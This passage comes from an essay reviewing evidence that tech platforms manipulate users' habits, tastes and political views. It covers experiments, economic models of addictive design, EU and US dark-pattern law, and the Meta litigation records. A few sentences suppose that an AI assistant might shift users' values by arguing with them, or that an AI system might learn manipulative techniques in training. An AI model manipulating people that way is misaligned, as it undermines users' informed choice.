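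At a rate of two extra purchases per 10,000 people, a campaign that reaches five million people produces 1,000 extra purchases. The company may earn a good return even though nearly everyone who saw the advertisement did what they would have done anyway.

The same experiments suggest why people overrate targeted advertising. Facebook tends to show an advertisement to users who are likely to respond, so those who see it buy more than those who don't, even if it has no effect on them. Gordon and colleagues tried to estimate the effects without the random groups, using over 5,000 facts about each user to correct for this. Their two methods gave median increases of 24% and 64% for the final steps, instead of 5%. (One of the three researchers worked at Meta, though Meta hardly benefits from a low figure.)

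### Habits

There is better evidence that using a product can have a lasting effect. In *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), about 2,000 American adults installed software that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that.

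Three weeks of being paid to cut down made it easier for people to use the apps less for at least six more weeks after the money ran out. If they had opened the apps only because of what the apps offered that day, their use should have returned to normal immediately. Since using the apps less reduced later use, by the same logic time spent on an app today makes people use it more next month.

A separate, randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on their own phones, which they mostly couldn't override on the spot. Most set limits without being paid to, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests that at least some of them were using apps more than they wanted to.

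The researchers define a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance. They estimated that, without such problems, people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, or 31% less. This is more than twice the effect of the time limits because using an app less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade.

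Participants understood their habit well enough to predict correctly that being paid to take a break would reduce their use afterwards. Yet when they learned three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, they barely cut down to prepare. That they mostly didn't act on what they knew casts some doubt on Susser and colleagues' view that people who notice an influence can regain control of the decision.

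The experiment doesn't show how much of the habit the companies caused, because the researchers didn't vary any feature of the apps. Activities that no company designs, such as gardening, can become habits too. The experiment does give some evidence against the idea that companies can make people want whatever is profitable. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, so the apps hadn't made these people content with how much they used their phones.

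### Tastes

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, describes three laboratory experiments on whether recommendations change what people like. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Before rating it, most saw the rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give. The researchers made up the number, which was either 1.5 or 4.5. On average, people who saw the low number before watching gave the episode 2.78, those who saw the high number before watching gave it 3.48, and those who saw no number gave it 3.22.

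A difference of 0.7 stars is a lot for one false number to produce, but it may reflect how people scored the episode rather than how much they enjoyed it. The difference was still 0.55 stars when people saw the number only after watching, too late for it to affect whether they laughed. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the difference shrank to 0.25, which could easily be chance. The simplest explanation is that people who were unsure what score to give relied on a number they trusted. Participants rated the episode straight after watching it, so we don't know whether the number made anyone keener to see another.

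*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, describes the effect as a distortion of the ratings people report, and warns that it gives the system an inaccurate view of what users like. A company that checks its predictions against such ratings will also overestimate how good its software is, because the predictions pulled the ratings towards them.

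A field experiment on Spotify comes closer to measuring taste. David Holtz and colleagues reported in 2020 that people given podcast recommendations based on their music listening streamed about 29% more podcasts than people recommended whatever was popular in their demographic group. The personalized recommendations also made each person's podcast listening less varied. People's choices seemed to change even in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't altered. They may have acquired a new taste or discovered shows that suited the taste they already had.

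To find out which, researchers would have to stop the recommendations and see months later what people chose for themselves. Such experiments are very hard to find. Kanwal and Tran cite no study for their example of a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan over a weekend. They do review psychological research showing that people often value an option more after they have chosen it, mainly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. If that carries over to recommendations, a music service should find it easier to influence someone new to jazz than someone who has disliked jazz for thirty years.

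### Political attitudes and values

Researchers have tested effects on political attitudes more thoroughly. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched random groups of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, and compared them with people who kept the usual algorithm. The experiment ran for three months around the 2020 US election, with over 20,000 people on each platform. The users who were switched spent much less time on the apps and saw a different mix of posts, but their views on political issues and their feelings about the other party didn't change measurably.

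Two newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, also in *Science*, reported in 2025 on about 1,250 users who installed a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, the extension raised or lowered posts in their feeds that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Seeing fewer of these posts made users feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount.

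In the other experiment, which *Nature* published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved them towards conservative positions on issues such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but didn't change which party they supported. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

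This may explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found so little. Many participants had used the algorithm for years, and three months without it may not have reversed any effect it had on them. So researchers can't conclude that an algorithm never had an effect just because they see no change after removing it.

The second X experiment is also the clearest case here of a feed's influence outlasting the feed. But people's opinions about an investigation in the news can change without their values changing. Kanwal and Tran cite international surveys in which values differ between generations and are closely linked to economic security. They also describe a theory that people form their core values early in life. If values change that slowly, a seven-week experiment would miss a company's effect on them.

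### Users who lead the software

When a person's feed and tastes both become more extreme, the person's tastes may have changed first. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the recommender's effect from users' own choices by using bots based on the viewing records of real Americans. For each of 125 real histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, for example by always taking the video listed as next.

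On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people with centrist histories and largest for those who had watched the most far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations mostly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but stayed longer on the homepage.

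These results count against Russell's suggestion that recommenders push people towards extremes, at least for political videos on YouTube since it changed its algorithm in 2019. They are weaker evidence on whether recommendations change people, because a bot has no tastes to change. The real viewers had also spent time on YouTube before the records began, so earlier recommendations could have helped form the preferences that Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat as the viewers' own. But other studies that followed real users for many months found that their viewing of radical videos didn't increase on average and closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web.

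Software can track people's behaviour closely and still give them things they would rather not have. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one for about 800 users, and asked the users about posts from both. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more attacks on the other political side. Users slightly preferred its posts overall, but not its political posts, which they said made them feel worse about the other side. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the posts were less hostile, but users may also have seen fewer views they disagreed with.

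This fits the YouTube result, since both companies' systems learn mainly from what people do. Cooper and Arnao note that platforms also survey their users but give far more weight to predicted engagement, because they have much more data on engagement.

### Small averages and large harms

Most of these studies report averages or medians, which can hide a product's bad effects on a small group of users. If autoplay added 100 minutes of viewing a night for 5% of the video app's viewers and nothing for the rest, the average effect would be five minutes, and the company could truthfully call that slight.

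The self-control experiment shows a similar pattern. Allcott and colleagues estimate in their 2026 brief that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. On these figures, that 13% accounts for over a quarter of all the unwanted time. The estimates for individuals come from the researchers' economic model, so they are less certain than the measured effect of the payments. They put the cost of such overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion to its American users. So social media can be well worth having for most people and still be bad for others.

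Averages also hide effects that cancel out. If a feed made a tenth of its users angrier and calmed another tenth by as much, the average level of anger wouldn't change. Ordinary samples may miss the people who matter most, too. In the YouTube study, only about 1% of viewing histories were made up mostly of far-right videos, so the researchers deliberately included far more of them because they thought such viewers were unlikely to volunteer for experiments.

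A small average effect is no reason to assume that a badly affected minority exists. In the YouTube study, the recommendations would have moderated the viewing of the heaviest partisans most. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will also find one that, by chance, looks harmed. There is decent evidence of such a minority for time spent on apps, but little for tastes.

### Weeks and years

Short experiments can miss effects that build up. Suppose a new feature directly adds 10 minutes of use a day, and that 60% of the extra time in one three-week period carries over into the next as habit. The total daily increase is 10 minutes in the first period and 16 in the second, and it approaches 25 after several months. A company that tested the feature for three weeks would see less than half of its eventual effect.

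Short studies can also make a passing effect look permanent. The people paid to cut down used the apps 19 minutes a day less in one three-week period and 12 minutes less in the next. If the difference kept shrinking by the same proportion, it would be under a minute about four months later. Effects on tastes might build up like the first example or fade like the second, and we would need much longer studies to know which. The television study did cover a year, and the effects were still small.

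Longer experiments wouldn't solve everything, because researchers usually change the product for some people while their friends keep the ordinary version. If an app makes everyone post more, each person has more to read, and an experiment on scattered individuals will miss most of that effect. Allcott and colleagues say their own estimate could be too low for this reason. They also note that short videos have become far more popular since their 2020 experiment, and that their participants were adults with an average age of 34. Adolescents are more sensitive to rewards and to what their peers think, according to research that Kanwal and Tran review, so results for adults may not apply to them.

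### Which kinds of influence remain assumptions

For the claim that companies can change wants, the most useful evidence is whether an effect outlasts the influence that caused it.

| What changed | Whether it lasted once the influence stopped | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A choice, through dark patterns | Luguri and Strahilevitz measured only the decision itself | Strong for the moment of choice |
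| A purchase, through advertising | Small effects on sales for up to a year | Strong that typical effects are small |
| A habit, through repeated use | Yes, for at least six weeks | Strong for the habit, weak on the companies' part in it |
| A taste, through recommendations | Hardly anyone has checked | Weak |
| A political opinion, through a feed | Partly, on X | Mixed, and different on different platforms |
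| A value | Nobody has tested this for long enough | Assumed |

Companies may well be able to change people's tastes and values, and an AI assistant that argues with its user might do so where a feed can't. But nobody knows whether recommenders have remade a generation's tastes or only reflected the tastes people already had.

Researchers have shown most clearly that companies can get people to do things they don't want to do, such as accept an insurance plan or scroll for longer than they meant to. A company could become much better at this without changing anyone's preferences.

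## Whether competition, paying customers and the law restrain manipulation

A company that can keep people scrolling for longer than they meant to might choose not to, because it could lose them to a rival, annoy its paying customers or break the law. These risks restrain companies to some extent, but competition and paying customers can also give them new reasons to manipulate people.

### When rivals compete for the same minutes

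In most economic models, anything a company does to attract more use also makes the product better for customers. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models features, such as infinite scroll, that increase use without making the product better. In this model, people benefit less from joining a more "addictive" service, but once they have joined, they have a stronger incentive to spend each additional minute on it.

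Each company first chooses how addictive to make its service. A user sees these choices and decides which services to join, knowing how she will behave afterwards. She can join several, and she then divides her time among them, up to some limit. The services are free, and each company earns money in proportion to the time she gives it.

In the paper's numerical example, a user who spends time *a* on a service with addictiveness *d* gets:

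- benefit = 1 − exp(*d* − *a*)
- pull of the next moment = exp(*d* − *a*)

exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. She also loses 0.5 for each unit of time, because she could have spent it on something else.

Suppose a user has 0.5 units of time. A company with no rival gets all of it even if its service isn't addictive, so it would gain nothing by making the service worse. After subtracting the value of her time, she is 0.143 better off.

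Now a second company offers an equally harmless service. If both stay harmless, she splits her time between them, and the variety raises her benefit to 0.192. But if one company raises *d* to 0.05, she moves time to it until both services attract her equally. That company gets 0.275 units of her time and its rival gets 0.225. The rival then does the same, and each company gets half her time again, but both services are worse than before. They stop at about 0.05 because she would drop any company that raised *d* further. Her benefit falls to 0.112, less than she got from the monopoly.

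With more time available, the result reverses:

| Time available | Addictiveness, one company | Addictiveness, two companies | User's benefit, one company | User's benefit, two companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

In one example, a user with one unit of time would spend only 0.69 of it on a monopoly's service if the service were harmless. To get the rest, the monopoly makes the service more addictive, until she is on the verge of leaving. Two competing companies can't make their services that addictive, because she could drop one and spend more time on the other. In this example, competition is better for her than monopoly if she has more than about 0.81 units of time.

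Ichihashi and Kim prove that competition is worse for users than monopoly when attention is scarce, meaning a user would spend all her available time on a single service even if it weren't addictive. Addictive features then can't increase the total time she spends, so companies use them only to take time from each other. Adding companies has much the same effect as reducing her available time.

We don't know how scarce attention is in this sense. The 21 minutes a day that autoplay added to Netflix viewing could have come from YouTube or from sleep. The model gives us reason to worry about rivalry if they came from YouTube, but if they came from sleep, a monopoly would have plenty to gain from autoplay too. Researchers could find out by recording everything people do in the evening when an app becomes harder to stop using.

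The result also depends on people using several services. If each user could join only one, companies would compete to be chosen, and addictiveness would fall to zero. The result applies only to features that gain users' time by making the service worse. When a feature gains their time by making the service better, competition improves quality however scarce attention is. The user in the model also foresees how addictive a service will be for her. Someone who underestimated this would accept a more addictive service, whether or not it had a rival.

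A time limit can help users. In the two-company example, a rule that cut the user's time from 1 unit to 0.5 would raise her benefit from 0.07 to 0.112, because both companies would make their services less addictive. She can't get this result by limiting herself, since no company redesigns its service for one person. This weakens the view that customers can protect themselves by making their own rules, which may save them time but don't change the feed.

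Companies can be stuck in the same way. Ichihashi and Kim find that when addictive features are expensive enough to build, every company would earn more if they all agreed to limit them. But a company that held back alone would lose users' time to its competitors.

### Whether dominance is the problem instead

Cooper and Arnao, who work at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, blame a lack of competition. A social network becomes more valuable as more people join, so people stay where their friends are even if they prefer another network's design. Because users pay nothing, the company can't charge them more when it improves their experience, and it designs the product to suit advertisers. Cooper and Arnao argue that companies would have to design for users if people had many good alternatives.

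Better designs exist. Researchers have tested feeds that rank posts partly by users' answers to surveys. "Bridging" systems promote posts that people on different sides of a dispute approve of. Companies have used these systems only for the notes that add context to posts, not for main feeds. Cooper and Arnao take the neglect of such designs as a sign of weak competition.

TikTok's arrival complicates Cooper and Arnao's argument. It grew very quickly from 2020, and YouTube and Instagram responded by building similar feeds. Cooper and Arnao answer that the new feeds still maximise predicted engagement, which benefits advertisers far more than users. They are probably right, but under Ichihashi and Kim's model we would also expect established companies to respond to a serious rival by copying its more gripping product, as YouTube and Instagram did.

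Cooper and Arnao also say that the rivals these companies do have depend on advertising and so face the same incentives. Adding another network funded by advertising might therefore change little. Interoperability, one remedy they mention, would let people on one network communicate with friends on another. It seems more promising because it would make leaving easier, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model the threat of leaving protects users.

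Calvano and colleagues are more hopeful about the effect of rivals. In their model, a company may do best to satisfy users who would be hard to win back, including those who leave for another app. Someone satisfied enough to have an 80% chance of staying might have only a 40% chance of coming back after leaving, and a very addictive rival lowers that chance further. The company may then have more reason to keep its users satisfied.

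Notifications have the opposite effect because they let a company call people back to its app, so it has less to lose by disappointing them. Competition from the same rival could therefore lead a company to make its app more satisfying or more addictive, depending on whether it loses more from disappointed users who stay away or from contented users who spend a few more minutes on another app.

### Apps that their own users would abolish

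Companies often cite heavy use as evidence that people benefit, as Zuckerberg did in court. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found a reason to doubt this, even if users aren't making a mistake. They may use an app because their friends do, while wishing that nobody used it.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with US college students, using real payments. They asked how much money a student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They also asked what the student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participating students at the university to deactivate together. In the 2023 version of their paper, they reported that students needed on average $59 to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave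 TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

These answers are consistent. Suppose a student values a world without the app at 0, using it along with her friends at −10, and being the only one without it at −50. She would pay up to 40 to keep her account and up to 10 to make the app disappear. An economist who looked only at the 40 would conclude that the app did her a lot of good.

As evidence, sales have the same weakness. A purchase tells us that the buyer prefers having the product to going without it while others have it, but not whether the buyer is glad that it exists. The student can't easily switch to a rival either, because she would have to get all her friends to switch at the same time.

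This isn't manipulation under the two-part test proposed earlier, because the students understood their situation and a full explanation wouldn't have made them less afraid of missing out. But it weakens the restraint on manipulation, because a company can treat users worse before they leave if leaving means losing touch with their friends. The experiments covered students, two apps and a four-week break, so the results may not apply to older people or to products that people use alone.

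### What changes when users pay

Many critics of advertising hope that companies would behave better if users paid them directly. Ichihashi and Kim's model partly supports this. In the model, a company that earns only a fixed fee gains nothing from extra use, so it doesn't make its service addictive.

Paying for services removes one kind of manipulation in the model, but users can still end up worse off. When the user in the example has 0.5 units of time, each of two companies can charge her 0.049 for a harmless service. She is then 0.095 better off, compared with 0.112 when the services were free and slightly addictive. Companies with addictive services compete harder in one respect. If she drops one service, she gets a lot out of spending the saved time on the other, so each company has to offer her more to keep her. A monopoly that charged a fee would take the whole 0.143.

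Real companies have further ways to profit from people who pay:

| Main source of income | Especially profitable users | What the company gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Those who stay longest | Making it hard to stop |
| Subscription | Those who pay but rarely use the service | Making it hard to cancel, or easy to forget |
| In-app purchases | Those who spend most | Hiding prices and odds, and prompting people at weak moments |

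Subscriptions show most clearly that charging users doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate them. The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied what happened when banks replaced customers' payment cards. A subscriber with a new card has to enter its details to keep a service, so doing nothing ends the subscription. Many more people left in the months when their cards were replaced. The researchers estimated that customers' inattention raised the services' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, which gives companies little reason to remind customers about their subscriptions.

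Companies lose business when customers expect to be trapped in a subscription. In an experiment with a European newspaper, Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain offered some readers a trial that renewed automatically and others a trial that ended by itself. Roughly a quarter to a third fewer people took the trial that renewed. However, these readers could see the renewal terms before they signed up. A company that hides how hard it is to cancel would avoid much of that loss.

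A free game with in-app purchases can earn its money from costs that players didn't foresee, as a printer company can with ink. In-app purchases also reward a company for finding the few people who can't stop spending. Ichihashi and Kim cite research in which adult players who engaged more with loot boxes, which give random virtual prizes, also had more gambling problems. This correlation may arise because people with gambling problems seek out loot boxes, but the game would still earn more from them.

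Many companies combine these sources of income. Netflix sells subscriptions and, on some plans, advertising. It also has some reason to keep subscribers watching, because frequent viewers are presumably less likely to cancel. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) studies a monopoly that both charges for content and shows advertisements, and finds that more profitable advertising can weaken the monopoly's incentive to improve the content.

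For example, suppose a keen viewer values a paid plan at 12, and better shows would raise this to 14. If people who don't pay get nothing, the company can charge her 12 now and 14 after improving the shows, so the improvement earns it 2. Now suppose advertising makes it worthwhile to offer everyone a free version, which she values at 7 and would value at 8.5 with better shows. The company can then charge her only the difference in value between the two plans, which rises from 5 to 5.5. The improvement now earns only 0.5 from her, because it also makes the free version more attractive.

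Advertisements in this model also make the cheaper plan unpleasant enough that keen viewers pay to avoid it. The model does not cover addictive design, and an earlier model by Choi and Jeon, which treats all consumers as alike, gives the opposite result for companies that earn money from both advertisements and subscriptions. Still, the first model is a reason not to assume that a company behaves like a subscription business just because some of its users subscribe.

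### What the law forbids

Several laws in Europe and the United States cover some manipulation. They define it differently, and none uses anything like the endorsement test.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article doesn't define "manipulate". The act's introductory text describes dark patterns as practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a design can count as one even if the company didn't intend the distortion.

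The article doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. It also applies only to online platforms, which are services that spread content their users supply, such as YouTube. The video app with the buried switch would fall outside the article if it showed only its own licensed programmes.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Despite the word "purposefully", it applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. Under the Commission's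 guidelines from February 2025, it can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending this, which is close to Russell's worry. But the threshold of significant harm probably excludes an app that wastes twenty minutes of each viewer's time a night.

The main federal law in the United States, the FTC Act, prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices and doesn't mention manipulation. The FTC calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. The test for deception resembles the account of manipulation as hidden influence, while the test for unfairness is closer to exploitation. The buried switch would be a hard case under both tests, because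 the company hasn't said anything false and a determined viewer could find the switch.

Another federal law, from 2010, requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The FTC tried to go further with a rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step in making it. California's privacy law is closer to the philosophers' definitions. It defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy", and agreement that a company obtains through one doesn't count as consent.

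| Law | What it forbids | Must the company intend it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces on online platforms | No | Applies to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative AI that distorts decisions and causes significant harm | Disputed, because of "purposefully" | Applies since February 2025 |
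| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Unfair or deceptive practices | No | In force for decades |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces of any online trader | No | Proposed in November 2026 |

### Newer rules on addictive design and chatbots

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close the gap that leaves out the video app, because Article 10 covers every trader with an online interface. It would also ban ten dark patterns outright, such as fake notifications and needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Stanciuc reports that subscribers could cancel online in a few clicks and that a free trial couldn't become a paid plan unless the customer actively accepted. Games would have to show the odds of paid loot boxes and couldn't sell them to anyone under 18.

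Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies could keep these features on by default but would have to let people switch them off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it worried about disrupting business models and consumers' experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group EDRi, thinks the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies have carefully tested on them. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in.

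That figure leaves out people who didn't want the EU to act at all. The autoplay experiment is better evidence that the default matters. If participants had been given only an off switch, the third who planned to leave autoplay off afterwards would probably have kept a feature they didn't want. Under an opt-in rule, the half who wanted it back would have needed only a moment to turn it on.

An off switch helps only if people can find it, and a company could hide it, as the video app did. Article 29 of the proposal tries to prevent this by banning interface designs that undermine the new rules, as Sibony and colleagues note. Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to clarify whether an addictive feature could break the general ban on manipulation even when it has an off switch. Otherwise, companies may treat the switch as a defence.

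The proposal is weaker on personal vulnerability. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article on targeted advertising leaves it out. That article would stop companies from targeting children or using sensitive data such as health records, but the doughnut shop could still text an adult whose purchases suggest a weak moment, though the general rules on unfair practices might prevent this.

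Some US states now have laws specifically for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar disclosure when a reasonable person could be misled. It also requires the chatbot to suggest a break at least every three hours if the operator knows that the user is a minor. Both states require procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this requirement. The two laws mostly cover disclosure and safety, so a chatbot could follow them and still make users feel guilty for logging off.

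A separate California law from 2024 restricts "addictive feeds" for minors. It counts a feed as addictive if the software selects posts using information about the user, whether or not anyone finds it hard to stop. This is much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, but it covers a personalised feed of chess lessons and leaves out a gripping feed that shows everyone the same posts.

### Whether enforcement changes designs

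DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, argued that Europe didn't need a Digital Fairness Act because the law already covers manipulative design, addictive features and subscription traps. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law often prohibits dark patterns, but says they have spread anyway. If both are right, Europe has needed better enforcement more than new rules.

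Companies have changed their designs when regulators targeted a particular feature. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok Lite, an app that let people in France and Spain earn points towards rewards such as gift cards by watching videos. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and in August made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU. The French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million around the start of 2022 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. That April, Google announced a button for rejecting all cookies. The button probably affected many people's choices, since Farronato and colleagues found that hiding the alternatives behind an extra click was the most effective dark pattern they tested.

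In December 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it tricked *Fortnite* players into buying things, for example through confusing buttons. Epic said it had already added a step in which players hold down a button to confirm a purchase. In Europe, Amazon made its Prime subscription easier to cancel after pressure from regulators.

In all four cases, the company changed a specific feature that outsiders could see. The cases don't show whether the company then made up the lost income with another trick.

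An unenforced ban restrains companies much less. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal without a licence, and some large companies removed them. But when the researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022, 82 still made money from random prizes. Companies that obeyed had given up income that their rivals kept, as the competition view predicts when restraint is left to each company.

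The proposed Digital Fairness Act might do better because it would let the Commission itself investigate widespread violations and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A national authority may hesitate to take on a company that operates in 27 countries. The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, but the law's text could still change. Even a well-funded regulator will find a missing cancel button more easily than a recommender that has learned which videos keep a particular person awake. To prove that a recommender does this, the regulator would need the company's own test results.

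## Whether companies' conduct gets worse as their influence grows

Courts have made some companies hand over the kind of internal records that a regulator would need. We can use these records to put a company's goals, designs and knowledge in chronological order. Drift is change over time, so a single bad year is not evidence of it.

### Meta: time spent and teenagers

Instagram grew from about 400 million monthly users in late 2015 to more than three billion a decade later. In a 2015 email that Kaley's lawyer showed the Los Angeles jury, Zuckerberg set a goal of raising users' time spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Another 2015 email included an estimate that four million children below Instagram's minimum age of 13 were using it. Michigan Public reports that the lawyer also showed goals for increasing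 the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

*‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) describes a deposition in which Zuckerberg said that Meta treated time spent as a major goal until some point in 2017 and has used other measures since. The lawyer challenged this with a 2022 list of "milestones", which projected that average daily use of Instagram would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that milestones weren't goals, only what the company expected to see if it did good work, according to the local news site KQ2. But a team that checks its progress against a number has some reason to push that number up, even if the company doesn't call it a goal.

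Some designs changed in ways that favoured longer use. In 2016, Instagram replaced its newest-first feed with one ranked by software. It later let people set a daily time limit, but TechCrunch reported that in early 2022 it raised the shortest option to 30 minutes, when users had previously been able to choose 10 or 15. This resembles the video app's hard-to-find switch, because people who wanted a tighter limit lost that option without being given a reason to watch more.

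In 2019, Instagram also banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and Zuckerberg then decided to lift the ban. He said he had seen no clear evidence that the filters would do harm. Kaley's lawyer said all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns, according to Education Week (2026).

The best public record of what staff knew is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in 29 states' case against Meta. It quotes a 2019 company presentation that found addiction was common on Instagram, and most common among older teenage girls. One employee worried that aiming for more sessions gave the company an incentive to make its product more addictive. Another wrote that the product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology". Zuckerberg received emails about problematic use in 2019, and agreed in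 his deposition that Meta knew it was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users. In 2018, the company had told the BBC that wanting something to be addictive was not part of its design process at any stage.

In 2020, Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happens when people stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it shut the research down because of this result. Meta says the study's method was flawed.

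These records show that Meta kept trying to increase use as it learned more about harm. They are weaker evidence that its methods became more manipulative. Meta set its goals for children's time when Instagram was a fraction of its present size, and its files mention addictive use as far back as 2008. In Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer believes, so an unchanged feature could become manipulative as the company learned more. Under the two-part test proposed earlier, what staff know makes no difference.

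A 2023 Instagram presentation suggests that Meta has a reason to limit overuse. In it, 56% of the teenagers surveyed said it was difficult to manage their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. If overuse drives people away, Meta gains something by reducing it, as Zuckerberg told the jury. Whether it gains enough to justify restraint depends on how long those teenagers stay before they leave and how much they watch in the meantime.

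### What the Meta cases have decided

In March 2026, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley and awarded her $6 million. Half of that was punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like* reports that Meta's share was 70%. The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube argued at trial that it isn't a social media platform.

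A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal this verdict too.

The states' case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. News reports often gave its value as $17 billion, but that is the most Meta might pay. The guaranteed sum is $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) notes. The rest of the money, and the strictest limits, depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms:

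| | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Meta's payment | $12.1 billion | $17.1 billion |

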